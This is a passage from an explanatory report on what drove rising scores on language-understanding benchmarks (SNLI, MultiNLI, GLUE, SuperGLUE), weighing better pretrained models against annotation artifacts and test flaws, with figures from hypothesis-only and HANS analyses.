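# Better Models or Harder Datasets: What Drives Progress on Language-Understanding Benchmarks

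## What do language-understanding benchmarks measure, and how did scores rise?

In machine learning, a benchmark is a fixed dataset with a scoring rule and usually a public ranking, which researchers use to compare models on a task. Language-understanding benchmarks test how well models understand text, such as whether one sentence follows from another or which person a pronoun refers to. Between 2017 and early 2021, the best scores on the main English benchmarks rose from nearly 20 points below estimates of human performance to about level with them or slightly above. Researchers kept replacing the tests with harder ones during this period, which makes the rise difficult to interpret. Part of it reflects better models, and part may reflect tests that were easier than they looked.

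Most of these benchmarks consist of questions with known answers, split into three sets. A model learns from the training set, its developers compare settings on a smaller development set, and its score comes from the test set, which it should never have seen. When the answers come from a short fixed list, the score is usually accuracy, the percentage of test questions on which the model's answer matches the answer key. An accuracy of 70% is hard to interpret without knowing what guessing would score and roughly what people would score.

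Natural language inference (NLI), which older papers call recognising textual entailment, is the task with the longest run of such tests. The model reads a premise and a hypothesis and picks one of three labels for how they relate. In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) gave their workers the example premise "Two dogs are running through a field" with three hypotheses.

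- "There are animals outdoors." This is an entailment, since dogs are animals and a field is outdoors.
- "Some puppies are running to catch a stick." This is neutral. The dogs might be puppies and there might be a stick, but the premise settles neither.
- "The pets are sitting on a couch." This is a contradiction, because the dogs cannot be running and sitting at once.

Workers applied a looser standard than logical proof, judging what was definitely true, possibly true or definitely false given the caption and ordinary knowledge of the world. The labels also depend on whether both sentences describe the same event. A report of a boat sinking in the Pacific contradicts a report of a boat sinking in the Atlantic only if both refer to the same sinking. Bowman and colleagues mostly avoided this ambiguity by tying both sentences to the same photograph.

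### SNLI and MultiNLI

Before 2015, hand-labelled inference datasets were small. The older textual entailment challenges had fewer than a thousand examples each, too few to train a neural network from scratch. Bowman and colleagues built the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) to fix that. They hired about 2,500 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker saw the caption of a photo, without the photo, and wrote three new captions, one for each label. The corpus has 570,152 sentence pairs, with 550,152 for training and 10,000 each for development and testing.

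For about a tenth of the pairs, including the whole development and test sets, four more workers chose a label. A label chosen by at least three of the five workers went into the answer key. All five agreed on 58% of these pairs, and about 2% had no majority and were not scored. A single worker's label matched the key 89% of the time.

Accuracy on SNLI measures agreement with a majority of five crowdworkers, on sentences that the same pool of people wrote under the same instructions as the training sentences. A model can raise its accuracy through better comprehension or by learning annotation artifacts, which are patterns in the workers' writing that give away the answer without the intended reasoning. The score alone doesn't show which of the two caused a gain. The first results hinted at how much accuracy a model could get from shallow cues. A classifier that relied on words, word pairs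 and their overlap reached 78.2%, slightly ahead of the best neural network in the same paper, at 77.6%.

Two years after SNLI's release, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) observed in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* that the best models were within a few points of human accuracy on it. They also thought its photo captions were too narrow, because captions describe concrete scenes in short sentences and rarely involve time, belief or possibility. Their replacement, MultiNLI, kept the SNLI procedure but took its premises from ten genres, including telephone conversations, fiction, government documents and travel guides. The dataset has about 433,000 pairs, and 387 workers took part in writing hypotheses and checking labels. Only five of the genres appear in the training set, so papers give two scores, "matched" for those five and "mismatched"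 for the rest.

Williams and colleagues trained and tested ESIM, a neural network then roughly tied for the best result on SNLI, separately on each dataset. It scored 86.7% on SNLI, and 72.3% (matched) and 72.1% (mismatched) on MultiNLI. Workers agreed with the answer key about equally often in the two datasets (89.0% and 88.7%), so noisier labels do not explain the 14-point drop, which came from the change of source text.

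### GLUE

A single dataset gives a narrow view of a model, so *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combined nine existing English tasks into the General Language Understanding Evaluation. Four are inference tasks: MultiNLI; RTE, which merges the old entailment challenges; QNLI, which recasts question-and-answer pairs as inference; and WNLI, which does the same with pronoun puzzles. Three concern whether two sentences mean the same thing. The other two use single sentences, one judging grammatical acceptability and the other the sentiment of film reviews. Entrants upload their model's answers to a website, which scores them against a largely private answer key.

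The GLUE score is the plain average of the nine task scores. Some tasks are scored by accuracy and others by correlation or F1 (a measure that balances false alarms against misses), so a GLUE score of 80 does not mean that a model got 80% of the questions right. Because the tasks are weighted equally, WNLI, with 146 test questions, counts as much as MultiNLI, with 20,000.

When GLUE launched, the best system scored 70.0. On WNLI, one of its tasks, none of the launch systems beat the 65.1% earned by always giving the more common answer. GLUE still became "a general marker of progress" for the field, according to *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), even though its nine tasks were ones that happened to be available.

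### What changed in 2018

Until then, a typical NLI model started with ready-made numerical representations of single words and learned nearly everything about sentences from the labelled examples of its one task. With pretraining, the model learns most of this from a large quantity of ordinary, unlabelled text before training on the task.

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the version of the recipe that became dominant. Its model, also called BERT, was trained on about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia to predict a random 15% of the word pieces, most of which were hidden. The original text provides the correct answers, so the training data can be as large as the text available. BERT also learned to tell whether one passage really followed another. To fine-tune the model for a task, the researchers added one small output layer and continued training the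 whole network on the task's labelled examples, for three passes over the data. Fine-tuning took an hour or less on one of Google's specialised processors.

Earlier systems had already used parts of this approach. ELMo fed pretrained representations into models designed for each task, and OpenAI's GPT fine-tuned a pretrained network that read only from left to right. Before GPT, the best score on the matched section of MultiNLI was 80.6%. GPT raised it to 82.1% and BERT to 86.7%. On GLUE as a whole, GPT scored 72.8 and BERT scored 80.5.

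Many later models applied the same idea at greater scale or with more careful training. RoBERTa kept BERT's architecture and its word-prediction objective. *RoBERTa* (2019) reports that a changed training procedure with much larger batches, on roughly the same text, raised MultiNLI accuracy on the development set from BERT's 86.6% to 89.0%. Ten times as much text and five times as many training steps added another 1.2 points. Google's T5 isolates the effect of model size more cleanly. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) reports GLUE scores for five versions of the model, ranging from 60 million to 11 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). The scores rise with each increase in size, from 77.4 to 90.3. The test stayed the same within each comparison, so an easier test cannot explain the gains. These comparisons don't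 show whether the models got better at comprehension or at exploiting patterns in the test.

### The human baseline, and how GLUE ran out of headroom

GLUE had no overall human score when it appeared. Nangia and Bowman (2019) supplied one in *Human vs. Muppet*. They hired crowdworkers and gave them short instructions and 20 practice examples per task. Workers who scored below 65% in practice could not continue. For each task, the researchers sampled 500 test questions (145 for WNLI), collected five answers per question and took the majority answer. The overall human score was 87.1, compared with 83.9 for the best model on 24 May 2019.

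That figure is based on a vote among five people, which cancels individual mistakes, so it is higher than a typical person would score. But the five had little training, which lowered their score. On one task, deciding whether two questions from Quora are duplicates, BERT beat the workers by more than 12 points of F1. Nangia and Bowman had trouble writing instructions that matched the supplied labels, while BERT could infer the labeling rules from 364,000 examples. On grammatical acceptability, linguistics PhD students in an earlier study had scored 4.9 points above the crowdworkers. Nangia and Bowman call their estimate conservative, which seems right for at least those two tasks.

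The human baseline lasted about two weeks. On 6 June 2019, Microsoft announced that its MT-DNN system had passed it, with 87.6 against 87.1. In May, a version of the same system, which Nangia and Bowman call BigBird, had scored 83.9 overall and 65.1 on WNLI. The version at 87.6 scored 89.0 on WNLI, after several groups found a way to generate extra training examples for the task's pronoun puzzles. WNLI makes up a ninth of the average, so its rise accounts for 2.7 of the 3.7 points gained. Without that rise, the average would have been about 84.9, still below the human figure. MT-DNN passed the human average but still trailed people at inference on MultiNLI, where it scored 87.9% matched and 87.4% mismatched against the human panel's 92.0% and 92.8%.

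By late July the leading GLUE entries had scores of 88.5, 88.4 and 87.6. These scores show saturation, which occurs when the best models score so close together, near the highest possible score, that the test no longer distinguishes them. Headroom is the gap between the best current score and the highest possible score. Nobody knows GLUE's highest possible score exactly because some answers in the key are wrong or disputable, so researchers used the estimate of human performance instead. That estimate was rough, and T5 later scored three points above it.

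Models can saturate a benchmark without solving the underlying task. GLUE came with a separate diagnostic set of inference pairs, which experts wrote to test particular features of language. One pair consists of "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying" and "I have never seen a hummingbird". The second sentence entails the first, but not vice versa. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is guessing, human annotators averaged 0.80 on this set. The best models scored 0.42 in mid-2019, when their GLUE average had already passed the human average.

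### SuperGLUE

The replacement was under way before GLUE fell. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019), in *SuperGLUE*, wrote that progress had "eroded headroom on the GLUE benchmark dramatically" and that the original no longer suited the purpose of measuring it. They asked the research community for proposals, received about 30, and ran both BERT and human workers on the ones that met their basic criteria. Tasks that were too easy for BERT went out, as did tasks that untrained people could not do. Difficulty in SuperGLUE therefore means difficulty for one model of late 2018. (Adversarial NLI, later the same year, carried the principle down to single examples.)

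SuperGLUE's final selection has eight tasks. RTE and the pronoun puzzles, now under their original name, WSC, came from GLUE. The six new tasks are three tests of reading comprehension (BoolQ, MultiRC and ReCoRD), one of cause and effect (COPA), one of word senses (WiC), and CB, a small inference set about whether a writer is committed to a claim. Only two of the eight are NLI in the strict sense, and SuperGLUE drops MultiNLI, so its score reflects inference less than a GLUE score does.

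The human baseline on SuperGLUE is 89.8. Wang and colleagues took four of its eight component scores from earlier papers and hired Mechanical Turk workers to produce the other four. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) reports that each of those four scores is based on 100 test questions, with answers decided by a majority vote of five workers. If the true accuracy is 90%, sampling error alone on 100 questions is about three points in either direction.

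BERT scored 69.0 on SuperGLUE, and 71.5 with extra training on related datasets. Wang and colleagues expected the remaining gap to human performance to be hard to close. By October 2019, five months after the benchmark's release, T5 was only 0.9 points below human performance. Surpassing it took until the end of 2020. According to *DeBERTa* (2020), a single Microsoft model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 89.9 on 29 December 2020, and a combination of several DeBERTa models reached 90.3 on 6 January 2021. Endicott, in *Microsoft's neural language AI model surpasses human performance in SuperGLUE test*, credits Google with surpassing human performance before Microsoft, with a T5 variant that scored 90.2 on 5 January, but the single DeBERTa model had done so a week earlier.

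The table gives the best or most influential test scores in order of date. MultiNLI figures are accuracy, matched then mismatched.

| Date | System | MultiNLI | GLUE | SuperGLUE | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2017 | ESIM, before sentence-level pretraining | 72.3 / 72.1 | – | – | Williams and colleagues |
| April 2018 | Best GLUE launch system, using ELMo | 74.1 / 74.5 | 70.0 | – | Wang and colleagues |
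| 2018 | Best result before GPT | 80.6 / 80.1 | – | – | Devlin and colleagues |
| 2018 | GPT | 82.1 / 81.4 | 72.8 | – | Devlin and colleagues |
| October 2018 | BERT | 86.7 / 85.9 | 80.5 | – | Devlin and colleagues |
| May 2019 | BERT with extra training | – | – | 71.5 | Wang and colleagues |
| 6 June 2019 | MT-DNN, **passes the GLUE human baseline** | 87.9 / 87.4 | 87.6 | – | Microsoft; *RoBERTa* |
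| July 2019 | RoBERTa | 90.8 / 90.2 | 88.5 | 84.6 (by October) | *RoBERTa*; *DeBERTa* |
| October 2019 | T5, 11 billion parameters | 92.2 / 91.9 | 90.3 | 88.9 | *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning* |
| 29 December 2020 | DeBERTa, single model, **passes the SuperGLUE human baseline** | – | – | 89.9 | *DeBERTa* |
| 6 January 2021 | DeBERTa, several models combined | – | – | 90.3 | *DeBERTa* |
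| 2019 | Human baseline | 92.0 / 92.8 | 87.1 | 89.8 | Nangia and Bowman; Wang and colleagues |

The rows are not strictly comparable. RoBERTa's MultiNLI and GLUE entries combine the answers of several fine-tuned models for each task, which usually raises the score, while BERT's MultiNLI figure comes from a single model. Small differences between neighbouring rows therefore mean little, but a 20-point rise on MultiNLI in two and a half years is far too large for such details to explain.

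Models passed the human baseline on SuperGLUE by an even smaller margin than on GLUE. WSC has 146 test questions and an eighth of the total weight, so one question there moves the average by almost 0.1 points, which is DeBERTa's entire lead over the human baseline. The single DeBERTa model scored higher than people on the three reading-comprehension tasks and lower on the other five. Most of its advantage came from MultiRC, where it led by nine points. Without that task, the human average is 93.1 and the model's is 91.9. The human figure for MultiRC also comes from a smaller version of the test set than the one used for the models. T5 had shown the same pattern a year earlier, and its developers suspected that the scoring of the reading tasks favoured machine-generated answers.

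*The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) raised the prospect that SuperGLUE would need replacing, just as GLUE had. In announcements of new models, a different kind of test displaced it. From 2020, developers increasingly used large language models such as OpenAI's GPT-3 without fine-tuning, giving them an instruction and perhaps a few worked examples in the input. Prompted this way, GPT-3 scored well below a fine-tuned DeBERTa on SuperGLUE, as *BERTs are Generative In-Context Learners* (2024) recounts, but it needed no separate training for each task. Exams suited such models better. MMLU, which appeared in 2020, consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from school mathematics to professional law, and became a standard entry in model releases. Harder exams followed, including MMLU-Pro, with more answer options per question, and GPQA, with graduate-level science questions. These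 exams test knowledge and problem-solving at least as much as comprehension of a given passage. The inference datasets have still seen some renewed use. *Lost in Inference* (2024), for example, uses SNLI and MultiNLI to evaluate large language models.

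## What are the competing explanations of the rise?

The question of what drove the scores up runs together three claims:

- Scores rose because models improved.
- Scores rose because the tests were easy or flawed.
- Harder datasets caused models to improve.

Benchmark scores can rise because models improved or because the tests are flawed. These explanations compete, though both can be partly right. The claim that harder datasets drive progress is an explanation of why models improved, so it can be true only if they did improve.

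Flaws that push scores up include annotation artifacts, adaptive overfitting and contamination. Adaptive overfitting occurs when many teams try many versions of their models and keep whichever does best on the same test set, so part of the winning margin is luck with those particular questions. Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, became a bigger worry once developers trained on text from across the web. *Recent Advances in Natural Language Inference* (2019), a survey of the field, concluded that the amount of real progress "remains a subject of debate", citing biases in the datasets and the difficulty of explaining how neural networks reach their answers.

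A harder test lowers scores at first, as ESIM's results on MultiNLI showed. *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) is a more extreme case. Its first test set contains only questions that one BERT model had got wrong, so that model scores zero on it by construction. A harder dataset can lead to later gains only by giving headroom or by supplying training data. Headroom helps indirectly, by letting researchers see which of two strong models is better and so which ideas to pursue. Training examples can improve a model directly if they contain something that the older examples lacked.

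### Four views

Many researchers hold that the gains are real and come from the models. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, credit more computing power and algorithmic breakthroughs. These include attention, which lets a network weigh each word of a passage against the others; the Transformer, the architecture built around attention that BERT and T5 share; and pretraining. *Challenges and Opportunities in NLP Benchmarking* also credits transfer learning, the reuse on one task of what a model learned on another. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, warns that researchers tend to publish analyses of a model's failures long after its release. None of the ten papers on pretrained models that Bowman randomly sampled from one 2021 conference's analysis track examined a model newer than summer 2019. Anyone who reviews that literature therefore compares the newest systems'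 successes with older systems' failures, and may wrongly conclude that the successes are not real.

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, think that the field had overestimated its success and that inference "remains a hard open problem". They argue that the workers who wrote SNLI and MultiNLI had to produce hypotheses quickly and so fell back on habits, such as adding a negation to make a contradiction or a purpose ("to catch a stick") to make a neutral sentence. Even if every label is correct, certain words then appear so often with certain labels that a model can often guess the label without reading the premise. Linzen (2020), in *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?*, explains that the test set doesn't reveal this problem because a random split gives it the same patterns as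 the training set. But artifacts explain a high score more easily than a rising one. Every model trained on the data had access to the same giveaway words, so they explain the rise only if newer models exploited them more.

Nie and colleagues see new data as the driver of progress. They write that challenging benchmarks have helped to advance AI but now "struggle to keep up with model improvement". They propose adversarial data collection, in which a worker writes hypotheses until a current model mislabels one, and other people check that the worker's label is right. Some of these examples form a new test set. The rest, together with the attempts that failed to fool the model, are used to train a stronger model, which workers try to fool in the next round. Each round therefore produces a test with room for improvement as well as new training data, and the benchmark becomes a "moving post"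 that should not saturate. Kiela and colleagues, several of whom helped build Adversarial NLI, turned the procedure into a public platform and hope for a "virtuous cycle" in which models and datasets improve each other.

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, agree that evaluation is "broken" but blame how benchmarks are built rather than how old they are. They want benchmarks to cover the whole skill being tested, have reliable answers, have enough statistical power to detect real differences between models, and not reward socially biased systems. In their judgement, no benchmark for a difficult, broad task met all four conditions. If they are right, replacing an old benchmark with a new one built the same way fixes little. They also reject adversarial data collection as a remedy because examples that fool a current model are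 "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark, so a well-built test could remain useful without being changed.

### Where the views agree and where they clash

Some researchers hold several of these views, which do not contradict each other. Samuel Bowman helped build SNLI and co-wrote the paper that exposed its artifacts. He and Dahl called the field's evaluation broken, and in the same year he warned colleagues against belittling the field's progress. Bowman and Dahl attribute near-maximum scores to "recent methodological progress combined with longstanding issues in crowdsourced data quality". Kiela and colleagues praise the models but also call the benchmark tasks "artificially easy".

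A single gain can have both causes. Of ten extra points, a model might get six on questions that require the premise and four on questions where the hypothesis alone reveals the answer. The two causes can also be hard to separate within one model, because a network that learns more from its examples will also learn more of their artifacts. Linzen objects that the standard procedure favours models that readily learn a dataset's patterns, whether or not those patterns hold outside it.

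Researchers disagree about what low scores on adversarial tests show. Kiela and colleagues take GPT-3's near-chance result on Adversarial NLI as evidence that models remain far from human performance. Bowman thinks that absolute scores on such tests are meaningless as measures of capability. Any model that makes mistakes would score zero on a test made up of its own mistakes. A careful person would also score zero on a test made up of questions where their reasonable judgement differed from the majority's. Much of the argument that earlier progress was an illusion relies on inferring a lack of understanding from low scores. Bowman's objection undercuts that inference but leaves open whether adversarial tests can still rank models against each other.

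### Where the model ends and the data begins

Before pretraining, the effects of model and data were fairly easy to separate. Every entrant trained on the benchmark's own examples, so differences in scores mostly reflected differences in networks. With pretraining, entrants also trained on text they chose themselves. Linzen estimates that T5 trained on about 130 billion words, roughly forty times as many as BERT. Both are Transformers with similar training objectives, and Linzen attributes T5's 20-point lead over BERT on SuperGLUE mainly to scale. T5 can be described as a better model, if its pretraining text counts as part of it, or as much the same model with more data. Leaderboard rankings can't show which description is right, because they compare combinations of architecture, text and computing power.

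*Language Tasks and Language Games* (Schlangen, 2019) separates progress through better models, better datasets and better tasks. A higher score on a fixed dataset seems enough to show that a model is better, whereas a better dataset needs an argument that it represents the task more faithfully. Schlangen notes that even the higher score is ambiguous when one model had more pretraining text than the other. In practice, rival groups trained on private text collections of different sizes, so nobody could say how much of a gain came from a new design. *RoBERTa* retrained BERT's architecture with more care and more text, and found that it could match or beat the models published after BERT, which raised doubts about what those models' new designs had contributed.

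Computation doesn't offer a clean third category. A common estimate of the arithmetic needed to train a language model is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model processes in training. If N stays fixed, training on twice as many tokens doubles C, so extra text is also extra computation. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which divides the credit for a decade of gains, puts the growth of models and datasets together on one side and new algorithms on the other. Algorithms and computation overlap too. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence that some innovations pay off more at larger scale, above all the switch to Transformers from LSTMs, an older design that reads text one word at a time. Part of that gain appears only when a developer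 has both the new design and the computing power.

The quality of the text matters as well as the amount. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that better training data has outweighed most recent algorithmic changes. Epoch AI's *the least understood driver of ai progress* calls the usual term "algorithmic progress" "probably a bit of a misnomer", since the standard measure counts anything that lets a model reach a given ability with less computation, including better data. Millidge's claim is about the data that goes into language models generally, so it could be true even if the narrower claim by Nie and colleagues, about benchmark datasets with hard questions, is false.

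Benchmarks also influence what goes into pretraining. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) describe developers who add examples of instructions and answers to the pretraining text, rewrite some of it to resemble exam questions, or choose the data mixture that scores best on benchmarks. None of this requires the model to see a test question, and the researchers regard it as acceptable or at least unavoidable. But it distorts comparisons between models that have had different amounts of such practice. A developer who keeps a batch of text because it raises a benchmark score may have both improved the model and fitted it to the test, and would not have chosen that batch without the benchmark, so all three claims can be partly true of the same decision.

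### Comparisons that would tell them apart

The explanations make different predictions when researchers change one thing and hold the rest still. Four comparisons do most of the work.

1. *Two models on one test.* As with the five sizes of T5, this rules out an easier test as the cause of a gain, but not better use of artifacts. To credit the architecture, researchers must also match the training. Linzen proposes standard pretraining collections for this purpose, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose fine-tuning every model on the same task data before testing.
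2. *One model on old and fresh tests.* Researchers write new questions by the original procedure and run the existing model on them. A drop points to adaptive overfitting or contamination, provided the new questions are no harder. Questions written by the same procedure will tend to contain the same artifacts, so an unchanged score does not clear the test of those. Questions written to avoid artifacts can expose them, but they introduce distribution shift, a difference in kind between the training data and the test data.
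3. *One model with old and new training data.* The architecture, the pretraining and the test stay fixed while the labelled examples change. This checks whether harder data teaches models anything. The old and new sets must be the same size, or the benefit may come from quantity alone. The test should also come from outside the new dataset, whose own training examples would otherwise have a home advantage.
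4. *One model before and after correction of the answer key.* The model's answers stay the same and only the marking changes. If its score rises, some of its apparent errors were errors in the key. Corrections also help to locate the label ceiling, the highest score that means anything given the wrong or disputed answers.

"One model" can mean a trained system or a modelling approach. *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?* (2021) distinguishes the two: researchers can only run a trained system on new questions, but they can retrain an approach from scratch on another benchmark. A trained system may do well on a fresh version of its own test even if its approach offers no advantage on other datasets.

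Most of these comparisons need both an older and a newer model, because the dispute is about a rise in scores, and testing one model shows only whether its own score was too high. Suppose the older model scores 80% on the old test and 75% on a fresh one. If the newer model scores 90% and 85%, the full ten-point gain also appears on the fresh test, although both models score lower there. If the newer model scores 90% and 78%, the gain on the fresh test is only three points.

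Researchers can also vary model and data together. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* trains small models on every combination of seven published model recipes and seven public text collections, all from 2019 to 2025. A recipe is better if it helps with every collection, and the same test across recipes identifies better data. The paper scores the models on ten benchmarks because the usual pretraining measure, how well a model predicts text from a fixed dataset, doesn't work when the datasets differ. Its division of credit between recipes and data therefore depends on what those benchmarks measure.

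The headroom explanation is harder to test than the others because headroom affects progress by influencing what researchers decide to build. Researchers developed BERT's successors while GLUE and SuperGLUE were the targets, and nobody can rerun those years without the two benchmarks. The available evidence is historical, such as whether gains sped up after a harder benchmark appeared and whether they also showed up on tests that researchers weren't targeting.

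## How much of the early rise came from flaws in the datasets?

Annotation artifacts inflated scores on SNLI and MultiNLI, perhaps by about ten points on SNLI, but they explain much less of the rise in scores. Between 2017 and 2019, newer models improved most on the questions where the artifacts point to the wrong answer. A model that had only become better at exploiting artifacts would have done worse on those questions.

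### How a hypothesis gives away its label

Gururangan and colleagues illustrate the workers' habits with the caption "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock". The contradiction in SNLI negates part of the scene ("A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks"), the neutral sentence adds that she sells the sticks to provide for her family, and the entailment just says that at least three people are on a loading dock. Other common contradictions don't use negation. Workers wrote that someone was sleeping, which rules out almost any other activity, or mentioned a cat, since many of the photos showed dogs. The instructions probably encouraged some of these habits, since their sample entailment, "There are animals outdoors", contains two of the words most typical of SNLI entailments. Length is also a clue to the label, because neutral sentences tend to be long and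 entailments short.

Researchers measure how much these habits reveal by training a classifier on the hypotheses and labels alone. Without a premise there is no inference to make, so the classifier should do no better than always choosing the most common label. Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, a simple program that classifies text only by the words and word pairs in it. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues independently ran the same test with InferSent, a neural network, in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018). Both classifiers labeled about two-thirds of SNLI and more than half of MultiNLI correctly.

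| Accuracy (%) | SNLI | MultiNLI matched | MultiNLI mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common label | 34.3 | 35.4 | 35.2 |
| fastText, hypothesis only | 67.0 | 53.9 | 52.3 |
| InferSent, hypothesis only (MultiNLI development sets) | 69.0 | 55.5 | 55.2 |

Poliak and colleagues tested a hypothesis-only model on ten datasets, and it did better than always guessing the most common label on six. The largest relative gains were on SNLI and MultiNLI, the only two datasets for which people were asked to write hypotheses. The model gained nothing on three of the five datasets where people only labelled existing pairs. Artifacts can come from automatic generation as well as hurried writing. On a dataset that researchers built this way from grammatical annotations, the model scored 86.6%, above the best published result for a model that saw both sentences (80.6%).

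MultiNLI shares some of the cues that give away labels in SNLI. In *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019) trained a model on SNLI using only the hypotheses and found that it still did better than guessing on MultiNLI. Good scores on both datasets are therefore not fully independent evidence of skill. The cues from MultiNLI were misleading on JOCI, a dataset with machine-generated hypotheses. A model trained on MultiNLI with both premises and hypotheses scored 41.2% on JOCI, and up to 48.8% after Zhang and colleagues reweighted its training examples to cancel the cues.

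### Easy and hard questions

Gururangan and colleagues split each test set into an easy set of questions that fastText had answered correctly from the hypothesis alone and a hard set of the rest. They then tested three leading models trained in the usual way, on both the premise and the hypothesis.

| Accuracy (%) | SNLI all | SNLI easy | SNLI hard | MultiNLI matched all | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
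| DAM | 84.7 | 92.4 | 69.4 | 72.0 | 85.3 | 55.8 |
| ESIM | 85.8 | 92.6 | 71.3 | 74.1 | 86.2 | 59.3 |
| DIIN | 86.5 | 93.4 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 87.6 | 64.1 |

All three models did more than 20 points worse on the hard questions, and Gururangan and colleagues concluded that such models "rely heavily on annotation artifacts". That seems right, but the gap probably overstates the reliance. Hard questions may be harder for other reasons, and mislabeled questions tend to land in the hard set because a classifier that guesses their true label is marked wrong. The hard set also contains only questions that fastText got wrong, so a model using only fastText's cues would score close to zero on it. DIIN scored 72.7%, which it could not have done without using the premise.

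The splits also show that MultiNLI was harder than SNLI partly because it has fewer easy questions. If it had had SNLI's share of easy questions, ESIM would have scored about 77% on it, closing only three of the twelve points between its scores on the two datasets.

None of these models used BERT-style pretraining. In *HypoNLI*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) compared three older models with three pretrained ones, which bears more directly on the rise. For SNLI, they used Gururangan and colleagues' hard set. They also built stricter sets by collecting phrases of up to three words that strongly predict one label in the training data. A question in these sets counts as hard if every such phrase in its hypothesis predicts the wrong label. In one hard question, the premise describes a bare-chested man fitting his head and arm into a toilet seat, and the hypothesis mentions a gentleman "with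 no chest hair". The correct label is entailment, but "no" goes with contradiction 83% of the time.

| Accuracy (%) | SNLI all | SNLI hard (Gururangan and colleagues) | MultiNLI all | MultiNLI easy (Liu and colleagues) | MultiNLI hard (Liu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InferSent | 84.5 | 69.3 | 70.4 | 92.7 | 54.4 |
| DAM | 85.8 | 72.0 | 70.5 | 92.0 | 55.1 |
| ESIM | 87.6 | 75.2 | 76.7 | 93.9 | 65.6 |
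| BERT | 90.5 | 80.3 | 83.4 | 95.2 | 75.0 |
| XLNet | 90.9 | 80.7 | 86.5 | 96.3 | 78.2 |
| RoBERTa | 91.7 | 82.7 | 87.2 | 96.5 | 81.4 |

RoBERTa's accuracy on MultiNLI was 10.5 points higher than ESIM's overall, 2.6 points higher on the easy questions and 15.8 points higher on the hard ones. The gain on easy questions was smaller partly because ESIM had only six points left to gain there, and the share of wrong answers fell by 43–46% on both sets. But if RoBERTa had improved by relying more on giveaway phrases, its score on the hard set would have fallen. On SNLI, hard questions make up a third of the test and account for about 2.5 of the 4.1 points gained.

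The difference between a model's overall SNLI score and its score on the hard set is a rough upper estimate of how much artifacts inflated the overall score. It is 15 points for InferSent, 12 for ESIM and 9 for RoBERTa. By this estimate, the inflation shrank as scores rose, so models improved more than their overall scores show, although those scores were too high for every model.

Cleaner training data helped less than better models did. *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2022) reports that BERT gained 2.5 to 2.8 points on the hard sets when its training data contained fewer artifacts. Switching from ESIM to BERT with the original data had raised the score on SNLI's hard set by 5.1 points.

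### Shortcuts that use both sentences

A hypothesis-only classifier can't detect a shortcut that depends on comparing the hypothesis with the premise. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models were judging entailment by shared words, and built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) to test this. It covers three rules of thumb that often work but are not valid. For each rule, they wrote five sentence templates where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one, then generated 1,000 examples from each template. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so guessing scores 50%.

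| Heuristic | Assumption | Example where it fails | BERT when the answer is entailment | BERT when it is not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | A premise entails any sentence made from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor." → "The doctor paid the actor." | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | A premise entails any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced." → "The actor danced." | 99% | 4% |
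| Constituent | A premise entails any complete phrase or clause inside it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran." → "The artist slept." | 98% | 16% |

The same BERT model, fine-tuned on MultiNLI, scored 84% on MultiNLI's own test. On HANS, it answered "entailment" almost regardless of the correct answer. For example, it always answered that "The judge called the lawyer" entails "The lawyer called the judge." It did better on some other templates, scoring 49% where the hypothesis repeated a clause that followed "if" or a similar word. ESIM scored 1–2% on the non-entailed examples in all three HANS categories. HANS is hard for people too, with crowdworkers averaging 76% and linguists 97%. But the crowdworkers did about equally well whichever answer was correct, so their mistakes don't look like the product of these heuristics.

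McCoy and colleagues mostly blame the training data. MultiNLI has 2,158 training examples that fit the overlap heuristic and only 261 that contradict it, so training does little to discourage the heuristic. BERT can tell subjects from objects in other tests, and it scored close to 100% on HANS after McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 similar examples to its training set.

This is strong evidence that BERT had learned a bad rule, but the rule doesn't explain much of BERT's score on MultiNLI. Together, the supporting and contradicting examples make up 2,419 of the 392,702 training examples, or 0.6%. If the test set has a similar proportion, always answering "entailment" for such pairs would add at most about half a point to a model's accuracy. A looser version of the rule, in which most of the words match, would apply to more questions, but HANS doesn't measure its contribution.

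### Why large datasets always contain artifacts

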